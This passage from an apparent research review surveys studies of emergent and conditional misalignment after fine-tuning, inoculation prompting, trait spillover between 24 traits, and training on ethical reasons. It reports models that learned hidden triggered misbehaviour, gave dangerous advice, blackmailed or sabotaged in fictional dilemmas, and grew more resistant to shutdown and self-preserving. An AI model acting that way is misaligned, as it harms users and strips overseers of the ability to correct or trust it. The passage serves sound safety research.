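Fine-tuning on insecure code, one of the datasets used to test GRASP, can change much more than how a model writes code. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 Python tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw that the user had not asked for and the assistant did not mention. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Such broad bad behaviour after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example is called *emergent misalignment*.

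The 6,000 examples of insecure code fit two rules equally well. A model could learn to write insecure code when someone asks for code, or to behave badly whatever the request. Researchers usually test which rule a model has learned by asking it eight open questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", and having another model judge the answers. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and 65% when the prompts evoked coding, so it had apparently learned a bit of both rules.

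The general rule may be easier to learn. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in which fine-tuning reached a generally misaligned solution more efficiently than a narrowly misaligned one. They fine-tuned models on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, and none produced a model that fitted the data equally well but behaved clearly better outside that domain.

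### How much bad data it takes

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples. They varied the share with bad answers and filled the rest of each set with correct answers to the same kind of request. On 44 general questions, broad misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong. When the bad answers were insecure code, it appeared only at 75% and was still mild.

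The model's activations changed at lower shares of bad data than its answers did. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into separate features, and found a "toxic persona" feature that responds to speech by morally dubious characters. This feature was clearly more active when only 5% of the data was bad, although the model gave no misaligned answers in the test. The researchers suggest that pretraining teaches a model many characters, and that fine-tuning strengthens the bad ones because they make the bad answers more probable.

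Wang and colleagues took the model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on good examples. They report that 200 examples fully suppressed the misalignment. After 140 examples (35 steps of four), 0.1% of answers were misaligned if the good examples were secure code, and 0.5% if they were correct health advice. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviours had not quite returned to their original level after 180 steps.

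Neither the share nor the number of bad examples determines the result by itself. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo 3 7B only on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, which made about 45% of its answers misaligned. Training on a random 5% of the set, about 295 examples, produced a slightly higher rate, while 1% had little effect. Wang and colleagues' 5% mixture had nearly the same number of bad examples, 300, along with 5,700 good ones, but the test showed no misalignment. The models and topics differ, but it looks as if the good examples prevented misalignment. By contrast, adding ordinary text hardly mattered for the rare triggers in the section on dataset size.

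The rate of misaligned answers also depends on which examples are in the set. Paulo and colleagues estimated each example's influence by comparing the weight change it causes with the change that would make misaligned answers more likely. Removing the most influential 20% of the career advice lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. Training on 5% of the bad data gave rates from 20% to 60%, depending on which examples were selected.

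### Clean on the standard questions

Wang and colleagues' good examples had the same form as the bad ones, whereas Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful chat. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures with different shares of insecure code, with three runs at each share. They asked the eight questions both in the standard way and with a system prompt instructing the model to fill in a template and give its answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the coding tasks.

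| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard questions, at every share up to 90% | below 0.4% | below 2.1% |
| With the coding prompt, 20% insecure code | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| With the coding prompt, 90% insecure code | 25.0% | 43.3% |

A developer who used only the standard questions would have concluded that a little ordinary chat data had solved the problem. Dubiński and colleagues call the misalignment that those questions miss *conditional misalignment*. It affects more than code, since the questions asked under the coding prompt are the same ones about money, marriage and ruling the world. Some misalignment remained under that prompt even when insecure code made up only 5% of the data. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same pattern with insecure code and with bad security advice. For the security advice, the added cue was a request to explain things as if to a complete beginner.

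Their second dataset is closer to the artificial ones in earlier sections. It consists of recipes in which every fish dish includes something poisonous, such as crushed oleander leaves on baked cod, and every other dish is safe. After training on a set with 20% fish recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the question about boredom mentioned a fishing boat, and 4.3% were misaligned when the question about making a quick buck specified "in the maritime industry".

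The separation was less clean in GPT-4.1, which gave some misaligned answers to several standard questions with only 10% fish recipes. This spillover grew with the share in both models. So the share still affects how much a model misbehaves in general, even when another cue predicts the bad answers perfectly.

### Dilution may change the cue

In the mixture of code and chat, every coding request has a bad answer and every other request has a good one. The coding context is therefore a 100% reliable cue for bad behaviour whatever the share of insecure code, and adding chat only makes the cue less frequent. GPT-4o's results fit this. Cutting the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% barely changed its behaviour under the coding prompt. But adding the first 10% of chat removed nearly all the misalignment on standard questions, because the rule "always behave badly" no longer fitted the data.

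Dubiński and colleagues explain their results by splitting the effect of fine-tuning into an unconditional part and a part tied to context. A small logistic model shows how this could work. Let the probability of a bad answer be

σ(−4 + *u* + *vc*)

where *c* is 1 if the prompt looks just like the harmful training data and 0 if it looks nothing like it. The weight *u* is a general tendency to behave badly, and *v* is a tendency tied to the context. Both start at zero, so the model begins with 1.8% bad answers. Harmful examples raise *u* and *v* equally. Benign examples from other contexts lower *u* and leave *v* alone. In a mixture, the harmful examples then raise *v* further to make up for the lower *u*.

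| Training data | *u* | *v* | Bad answers in other contexts | Bad answers in the training context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful only | 4 | 4 | 50% | 98% |
| Harmful and benign, mixed | 0 | 8 | 1.8% | 98% |
| Harmful first, then benign | 0 | 4 | 1.8% | 50% |

The numbers are invented, and the table assumes that training continues until the model fits the data about equally well in each case. The share of harmful examples affects how long that takes but not the final weights. A test prompt usually only partly resembles the training data. With *c* = 0.4, the model trained on the mixture would give 31% bad answers.

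If this account is right, benign examples should work differently when they come from the same context as the harmful ones. Suppose 75% of coding requests have bad answers and the rest have good ones. Context then can't separate the good answers from the bad, and in the logistic model 19% of answers in other contexts are bad. The two studies fit this pattern. Wang and colleagues still found misalignment on general questions with 25% secure code in the data, while 10% ordinary chat was enough to hide it from Dubiński and colleagues' standard test. The studies used different questions and judges, but Wang and colleagues' judge was stricter, which makes the contrast more striking.

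The order of training also matters, roughly as the logistic model predicts. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code first and then on 10,000 benign chats. Only 0.41% of its answers under the coding prompt were misaligned, nearly all of them on two of the eight questions. That is about ten times the rate without the prompt, but far below the 22.3% after training on a mixture with 20% insecure code. In the logistic model, nothing raises *v* once the harmful examples stop, so every further drop in *u* also reduces bad behaviour in the training context.

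One result suggests that context can become a cue even without benign data. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (Saxena, 2026) trained three models on bad medical advice and no benign data. Every prompt ended with an instruction to reply between a start tag and an end tag.

| Model | With the instruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 22.8% | 0.0% |
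| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.0% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12.2% | 1.0% |

Adding benign medical advice without the instruction hardly changed these figures. Even models trained without this benign advice, which had seen no examples of good answers to other prompts, gave misaligned answers almost only when the instruction was present. Rewording the instruction roughly halved the effect in Qwen. The separation was weaker with risky financial advice, where 6% to 16% of answers were misaligned even without the instruction.

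The logistic model can produce this result if the instruction is easier to detect than the general tendency. If the instruction's input is three times as large, it gains influence nine times as fast, as in the earlier calculation with inputs of different sizes. The instruction then accounts for 7.2 of the total rise of 8 and *u* for 0.8, which leaves 3.9% bad answers without the instruction. An easily detected instruction can therefore limit the general tendency, as benign data do in a mixture. Both effects probably operate in real training sets, so I would not attribute the two sets of results to either one alone.

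Even without a fixed instruction, emergent misalignment depends on how closely a prompt resembles the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used the model's activations before fine-tuning to measure how far each of 822 test prompts was from the average training prompt. After training on harmful data alone, models behaved worse on the closer prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They grouped the prompts into bins of up to 20, which smooths out much of the noise. Format also mattered, as training data written as code completions caused about half as much misalignment as the same content written as requests for advice.

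The spread of misalignment seems to depend more on the task than on the topic. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, fine-tuned models on bad answers from one of 12 combinations of topic (medicine, finance or sports) and task (advice, tutoring, critique or summaries). Misalignment spread easily to the same task on a new topic and less easily to a new task. Developers testing for conditional misalignment should therefore vary the task in their test prompts as well as the topic.

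### Questions that peak at intermediate shares

Dubiński and colleagues found that misalignment under the coding prompt rose steadily with the share of insecure code when averaged over the eight questions, but not on every question. On some, it jumped suddenly. When they offered GPT-4o one wish, the rate of misaligned answers fell over part of the range as the share increased. This fall is unlikely to be noise, because they trained six models each at 20%, 50% and 90%, and the 95% intervals at the peak and the trough did not overlap.

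The logistic model can't produce such a peak. If the amount of training stays the same and the share of harmful examples grows, more updates raise both weights and fewer lower *u*, so the rate under the coding prompt can only rise or level off. The idea that context becomes the cue explains the averages and the gap between the two kinds of prompt, but not the results on these questions.

A model trained on more code may answer some questions with code, which judges don't count as misaligned. Wang and colleagues think this likely explains why their code-trained models scored low. Counting the types of answer at each share of harmful examples would test this. Alternatively, more harmful data may teach the model more precisely when to behave badly. In Paulo and colleagues' experiments, adding bad advice beyond the first 5% somewhat lowered the rate of misaligned answers to general questions,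 although there were no benign examples to dilute the bad advice.

Differences between questions are partly predictable before training. Zhang and colleagues used a model's activations on each question before fine-tuning to predict how harmless its answers would be afterwards, and explained 20% to 50% of the variance. They didn't vary the share of bad data, so their method may help predict which questions are vulnerable, but not the share at which harmful answers to them peak.

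Making the examples more blatantly harmful doesn't consistently increase misalignment either. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) ranks four datasets by how explicit the harm is and reports how much misalignment each caused in Qwen2.5. Insecure code, the least explicit, caused almost none. Bad medical advice caused the most (21.7%), followed by risky financial advice (13.9%) and extreme sports advice (6.4%), which was the most explicit.

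### Inoculation prompting

Developers can also leave the bad answers in the data and change the prompts. In *inoculation prompting*, they add an instruction to the training prompts that requests or permits the bad behaviour, and leave it out when people use the model. In Anthropic's example, the training answers contain code written to cheat on software tests, and each prompt includes an instruction to cheat. The instruction is a new cue that accounts for the behaviour, so training puts less pressure on the model to learn it as a general habit.

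Betley and colleagues' first study had already found some evidence of this. They trained models on the same insecure code, but in these examples the user explicitly asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. They found no broad misalignment.

Inoculation prompting can keep a model from learning one trait while it still learns another. In a toy example from *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025), every training answer is in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts include "You always speak in Spanish", the model learns to use capitals but still answers in English afterwards. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction brings the model's behaviour closer to the training answers before training begins, so training has less to change. In the logistic model, if the instruction alone raises the score from −4 to +4, both weights stay near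 zero.

On this account, an instruction that brings out the behaviour more strongly should work better. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites evidence for this correlation, but also reports that many inoculation prompts fail to bring out any bad advice, possibly because the original model refuses.

Part of inoculation's benefit may come from repeating a fixed phrase in every training prompt, because such a phrase can become a context cue whatever it means, as Saxena's formatting instruction did. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that arbitrary fixed prompts can also keep traits from generalising, including ones the developer wants. They could not determine how much of inoculation's effect this explains. Rewording the prompt across examples sometimes restored the wanted traits, but it often weakened the suppression of the unwanted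 ones.

The meaning of an inoculation prompt does seem to affect how well it works. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that a strong inoculation prompt cut emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three models with 6.9 billion parameters, and that prompts that elicited the trait worked better than placebo prompts. Dubiński and colleagues also report that inoculation reduced misalignment by 75% to 90% in an earlier study of Anthropic's production reinforcement learning.

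However, the model can still show the behaviour when the new cue is present, and it often responds to a broader range of cues than the developer intended. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model behaved well without a system prompt, but harmless system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" brought out misaligned answers. In another experiment, even an instruction that meant the opposite of the inoculation prompt could trigger the behaviour. Results varied widely between training runs. GPT-4.1 trained on the data with legitimate requests for insecure code had a similar weakness, giving 7.1% misaligned answers when the test questions had a classroom framing.

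Two changes to the training data reduced misalignment. When GPT-4.1 was trained on wrong trivia answers it had written itself, 11.6% of its answers under the inoculation prompt were misaligned, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training answers. For DeepSeek-V3.1, including the written reasoning behind the training answers lowered the rate from 6.3% to 3.1%.

Other researchers have tried to control more tightly which cues elicit the bad behaviour. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) ties the behaviour to an invented word, but similar English phrases often still elicit it. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds a small set of clean examples that show the wanted behaviour without the unwanted one. This reduces leakage and preserves more of the wanted behaviour, though the model still misbehaves when explicitly asked to. Suppressing the unwanted behaviour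 may also not be enough to produce the wanted one. On a maths test in which users make false claims, *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* finds that inoculated models rarely go on to give the correct answer.

### The share seen in pretraining

All these studies vary the fine-tuning data. Askin and colleagues also varied pretraining, which is too expensive to repeat for a large language model, so they used a small model and an artificial language. Each input names a task and then lists a sequence of items, and the task determines which items to return. Every task has two valid answers. In the easiest task, they are the last item and the first item. Askin and colleagues call one answer "aligned" and the other "misaligned", although neither is better or more harmful.

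They pretrained four models in which 32.5%, 55%, 77.5% or 100% of the examples had the misaligned answer. Each model then learned to give the aligned answer everywhere. Finally, they fine-tuned it for eight steps on misaligned answers to one task in one domain (a set of items with its own typical order) and measured how often it gave misaligned answers in the other 95 combinations of task and domain.

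| Task used in the last step | Misaligned answers elsewhere | Relative to the rate in the trained combination |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 15–18% at every pretraining share | 0.27–0.31 |
| Hardest | from about 7% at the lowest share to 15% at the highest | from 0.20 to 0.37 |

In the hardest task, the items are split into two hidden halves, and the model has to return every item in one half. Askin and colleagues suggest that a model must have seen the misaligned answer to such a task often in pretraining before a few fine-tuning steps can spread that answer widely. For the easy task, even the lowest share of misaligned answers may have been enough.

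Higher rates of misaligned answers before the last step probably don't explain the effect of more misaligned pretraining, because both tasks started from the same four models and higher starting rates should have raised the figures for the easy task as well. The evidence is still limited, since there was apparently only one pretrained model at each share and no share was below 32.5%. It is consistent with the results for RoBERTa, where the amount of pretraining changed which cue the model relied on after identical fine-tuning, but it can't be used to estimate how much harmful text in a real pretraining corpus would worsen emergent misalignment.

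## Traits that change although the training data do not mention them

The examples that cause emergent misalignment are harmful, so a developer who reads them has some warning. Fine-tuning can also change a model's values or character when the examples look harmless and are unrelated to the trait that changes. *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which a user asks for a kind of bird and the answer is a 19th-century name that is no longer used. After three passes through this set, GPT-4.1 behaved as though it were the 19th century even when the question had nothing to do with birds. It said there were 38 US states and named the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

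Betley and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 19th-century speaker would give an archaic bird name half the time and a modern assistant would give one 5% of the time. Each training example then multiplies the odds in favour of the 19th-century speaker by ten, so six examples would turn million-to-one odds against that speaker into even odds. But the data fit a character who is old-fashioned only about birds equally well. Each training example is equally likely under both old-fashioned characters, so adding examples can't change the odds between them. The same is true of the values and styles in the Deep Value Benchmark.

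The outcome therefore depends on which character the model favoured before fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues suggest that GPT-4.1's pretraining data contained many 19th-century speakers but none who were old-fashioned only about birds, and that the narrower character may be more complex for the network to represent. They call these ideas speculative and note that explaining a result afterwards is different from predicting it.

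### A forecast that failed

In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-32B to name a favourite sports team. One copy learned from 99 examples with teams from the American South, and the other from 98 examples with teams from coastal states. Terry predicted that the Southern copy would become more conservative and the coastal copy more liberal. The prediction proved wrong on nine political questions, chosen in advance, that the models had to answer with a number from 0 to 9.

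Both copies changed a lot, but mostly in the same way. The original model rated its support for gay marriage at 9 almost every time, while both copies occasionally answered 1. The original rated its support for the US immigration enforcement agency at 5, while both copies often answered 0. Both copies also moved towards supporting gun rights and abortion, so neither moved in a clear political direction.

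The two datasets differ in region but are otherwise nearly identical, with the same question and similarly short answers that name a favourite. Terry suggests that the copies may simply have learned to express opinions, which the original model usually denies having. The copies also became less coherent. For example, when asked to explain the score of 1 for gay marriage, the Southern copy sometimes replied that it should have been a 9.

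The formulas in earlier sections start from a known list of cues. Here the list is open-ended, because the link between a team and a political opinion comes from pretraining text, and a researcher can't find it by counting team names. Candidate cues such as Southern identity, love of sport or having opinions at all each appear in every example, so frequency and reliability can't distinguish between them.

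### Measuring spillover between 24 traits

Even if the responsible cues are unknown, the changes may still be predictable from other experiments. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, October 2026) tested this with 24 traits, including power-seeking, sycophancy, spitefulness, care for animals and a tendency to claim sentience. Each trait had at least 100 test questions. A language model judged whether each answer gave any evidence about the trait and, if so, scored it from 0 to 100. The researchers also rewrote or replaced questions whose reference answers differed too much on other traits.

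They induced each trait in four ways:

- a system prompt that tells the model to show the trait
- eight examples in the prompt
- supervised fine-tuning on 50 example answers
- GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same question, with the judge's score as the reward

The models were Qwen3.5-9B, its base version (before post-training), and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. Not every method was available for every model. The researchers left out 24 of the 240 runs because the intended trait had barely changed.

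*Spillover* is the change in trait B when the experimenter induces trait A:

*S*(A → B) = score of B afterwards − score of B before

The score is the average over the questions of the log-odds ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)), divided by the trait's standard deviation, where *q* = (*j* + 0.5)/101 and *j* is the judgement for each question. The log-odds magnify changes near the ends of the scale, so a rise from 90 to 99 counts almost as much as one from 50 to 90.

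Spillover onto other traits was typically about a quarter as large as the change in the intended trait. The table shows how well each predictor ranked the spillover from supervised fine-tuning, over all pairs of different traits.

| Predictor | Rank correlation with actual spillover |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt for the same trait | 0.58 |
| Average spillover from fine-tuning on the other traits | 0.58 |
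| GRPO for the same trait | 0.42 |
| Forecast by Claude Opus 5.5 | about 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on data meant to induce no trait | 0.34 |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
| The models' forecasts of their own changes | 0.24 |
| The reverse effect, from B to A | 0.18 |

For GRPO, too, the best predictor was the results of the same method on other models, with a rank correlation of 0.63. A developer could therefore learn something by first fine-tuning a different, perhaps cheaper, model on the planned data. But a rank correlation of 0.71 leaves about half of the variance in the ranks unexplained, and the developer has to run the planned experiment on another model to get the prediction.

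The agreement between models may also come partly from the training answers, which were the same for all three. Any answer written to show one trait also has a tone, a length and hints of other traits. Hunter and colleagues say they cannot cleanly separate the effects of the data from those of the model. In an earlier experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on answers that other models had written without instructions to show any trait. Llama's traits moved towards those of the model that wrote the answers when that model was Qwen3-8B (correlation 0.90) or GPT-4.1 mini (0.71), but for Nemotron the correlation was 0.38, no better than chance.

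### Changes that hardly depend on the trained trait

The average spillover from the other traits predicts as well as a system prompt for the trained trait, even though the average does not depend on which trait was trained. Hunter and colleagues call this common change *drift*. With drift, Qwen3.5-9B claimed to be sentient more often, refused fewer harmful requests and showed less care for the user. These changes closely followed the differences between the assistant and its base version (0.88), so almost any fine-tuning seems to undo some of what the model learned in post-training. The changes in Terry's two copies may have a similar cause, since both gave opinions that the original model tended to disclaim.

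Knowing about drift may help people predict side effects from training data more than studying each dataset would. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) showed 21 machine learning researchers samples from 64 datasets, each chosen because it caused an unexpected behaviour. For each dataset, the researchers picked one of eight behaviours. They were right in 63% of trials, and GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 86%. Random guesses would have been right in 50%, because many datasets caused several of the behaviours.

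Much of that lead comes from one answer, "resisting shutdown". The model named the behaviour each dataset was chosen for in 57% of trials and otherwise usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets caused. Someone who gave that answer every time, without reading anything, would have beaten the researchers. Ye and colleagues think fine-tuning simply made the model more likely to engage with questions about shutdown, which it had previously answered with disclaimers.

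A larger collection of 6,575 datasets also supports testing on other models. Of these datasets, 72% caused the intended side effect in all five of the other models tested. Only 53% did so among the datasets whose side effect three language models had all failed to guess, so a trial on another model is less dependable for the side effects that are hardest to predict.

### Weak symmetry and what developers have to test

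Under supervised fine-tuning, the effect of training for one trait on a second is a poor guide to the effect of training for the second on the first (the correlation is 0.18). For example, training for honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59 on the scale above, but training for narcissism lowered honesty and humility by only 0.08. A developer who wants to avoid training for harmless-looking traits that make a model more power-seeking therefore can't reliably identify them by training one model to seek power and seeing which of the other 23 traits rise. The developer has to fine-tune on each harmless-looking trait and then test for power-seeking.

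Fine-tuning models to claim sentience raised self-preservation by 1.10. Fine-tuning for cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 and made the models more punitive. Self-preservation and harmful compliance rose in all three models, but there was only one run for each combination of trait, method and model. Supervised fine-tuning also failed to increase agreeableness or care for the user in both assistants, so the study provides little evidence about the side effects of training for those traits.

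Symmetry was a much better predictor for GRPO, at 0.56. Hunter and colleagues don't explain the difference, but a short calculation suggests one possible reason. Let *J*_A be the model's average score on trait A, and ∇*J*_A its gradient with respect to the weights. A small training step of size η along this gradient changes trait B by about

η ∇*J*_A · ∇*J*_B

GRPO uses the judge's score as the reward, so training on trait A roughly follows ∇*J*_A, the gradient of that score, and changes trait B by about η ∇*J*_A · ∇*J*_B. Training on B changes A by about the same amount. Supervised fine-tuning on A instead follows the gradient of *L*_A, the log-probability of 50 particular answers, and changes B by about η ∇*L*_A · ∇*J*_B. Fine-tuning on B changes A by about η ∇*L*_B · ∇*J*_A, which can be quite different because the two sets of answers also differ in tone and style. Real training takes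 many steps and the study rescales each trait, so even GRPO's effects should be only roughly symmetric.

### Training on the reasons

When demonstrations fit many possible values, a developer can try to include the intended reason in the training data. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested this at Anthropic on fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful action in 22% of cases.

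| Further training of Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

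In the first two datasets of similar dilemmas, the AI declined the harmful option every time, so both datasets showed the right action equally often. The rate of harmful actions after training still differed by a factor of five. Kutasov and colleagues produced the better answers by giving Claude instructions about values such as honesty and transparency while it wrote them, then removed the instructions before training. The results were similar when they cut the datasets to the same number of conversations.

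In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the model only discusses it, so the data are much less like the test. Training on them still worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about dilemmas like those in the test. The model trained on advice also had the best overall result on a broader automated audit, whereas training on the test-like dilemmas improved the test score without a comparable improvement in the audit. Training on cases like the test can therefore stop the test from revealing a problem that the model still has.

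Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. Without this final rewriting, the rate of harmful actions after training on advice was 19%, hardly better than with no training. So the content of the answers seems to matter more than who faces the dilemma, although we can't tell from the study exactly which part of the content is responsible.

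Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories in which AIs behave well. Training on a large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In a smaller Claude model, the gains from training on constitutional documents persisted through later reinforcement learning. The researchers suspect that in unfamiliar situations a model relies on what it learned about AIs in pretraining, partly from science fiction. In one test, Claude behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

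Li and colleagues, who had steered Llama's values with documents about cheese preferences, also compared documents that presented the same five rules in different ways. Adding the reasons for each rule reduced misbehaviour in new situations, but so did adding more detailed rules. Reasons worked better against one kind of failure, in which a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify doing harm. In Qwen 2.5 32B, the rate of this failure fell from 20% to 2% with reasons and to 12% with more detailed rules.

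A later assessment from Anthropic's interpretability team is less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This doesn't contradict the earlier results, which showed, in older models and on a limited set of tests, that some training data generalise far better than others. But it suggests that seven months later Anthropic still had no dependable way to make good character generalise.

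The Bayesian account may explain why unwanted traits can spread from a few examples while good character often does not. A modern assistant would almost never give 208 archaic bird names, so those answers are strong evidence for a different character. Many characters would decline to blackmail someone, including one that cares about people and one that merely recognises a test. If both are equally likely to decline, more examples of declining can't distinguish them. An explanation of why blackmail is wrong may be better evidence, because the character that cares about people is more likely to give it.

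### Cues or whole characters?

One view is that values are cues like any other but harder to name. On this view, all 208 bird examples share the property "speaks like someone from the 19th century", which pretraining has made easy to extract. In *Homeopathic Learning*, contrasting examples with modern bird names could tie the old-fashioned character to a particular context, and a simple regression model gives a possible explanation. If this view is right, the methods in earlier sections still apply once someone identifies the relevant property.

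Alternatively, training may select among whole characters. Wang and colleagues suggested this for emergent misalignment, proposing that training makes some of the characters learned in pretraining more probable. The persona selection model, which Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah proposed in 2026 and Hunter and colleagues describe, extends the idea to post-training in general. If so, a single cue would be the wrong unit to measure, because each training example counts as evidence for or against a complete set of traits.

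One of Betley and colleagues' experiments is hard to explain without something like a character. They trained a model on the benevolent goals of the robot in *Terminator 2*. When a prompt gave the year as 1984, when the first film is set, the model could adopt the malevolent goals of that film's robot. The training data never included that year, and every example showed benevolent goals.

Hunter and colleagues found broader support in how traits changed together. The changes formed similar clusters in all three models. One cluster combined narcissism, claims of superintelligence and a taste for risk. In another, care and agreeableness changed in the opposite direction to punitiveness. The last combined honesty, cooperation and rule-based ethics. These clusters accounted for about half of the variance in the analysed traits and partly resemble human personality.

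Two results do not fit the persona account well. A coherent character should not depend much on how the developer induces it, but the correlation between spillover from GRPO and from supervised fine-tuning was only 0.42. A cooperative person is also usually agreeable, but cooperation made the models less agreeable and made them care less about the user. Hunter and colleagues conclude that the persona account is partly right but leaves much unexplained. When they told Claude Opus 5.5 to base its forecasts on a particular theory, such as surface style, simplicity bias or personas, no theory clearly did better than letting it choose its own approach.

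The two views differ on what should happen when a developer corrects one trait. Suppose the developer trains the bird-name model on some modern answers about recent inventions. The model should then stop praising the telegraph. It might still say there are 38 states if its old-fashioned traits are separate cues, but that error should also disappear if the traits belong to one character. The closest evidence comes from research on emergent misalignment, where Wang and colleagues found that training on correct health advice removed nearly all the broad misalignment caused by training on insecure code. This supports the character view, or at least the idea that many behaviours share a cue. Lindsey's observation about narrow contexts supports separate cues, so which view is right may depend on the trait and on how the developer trains the model.
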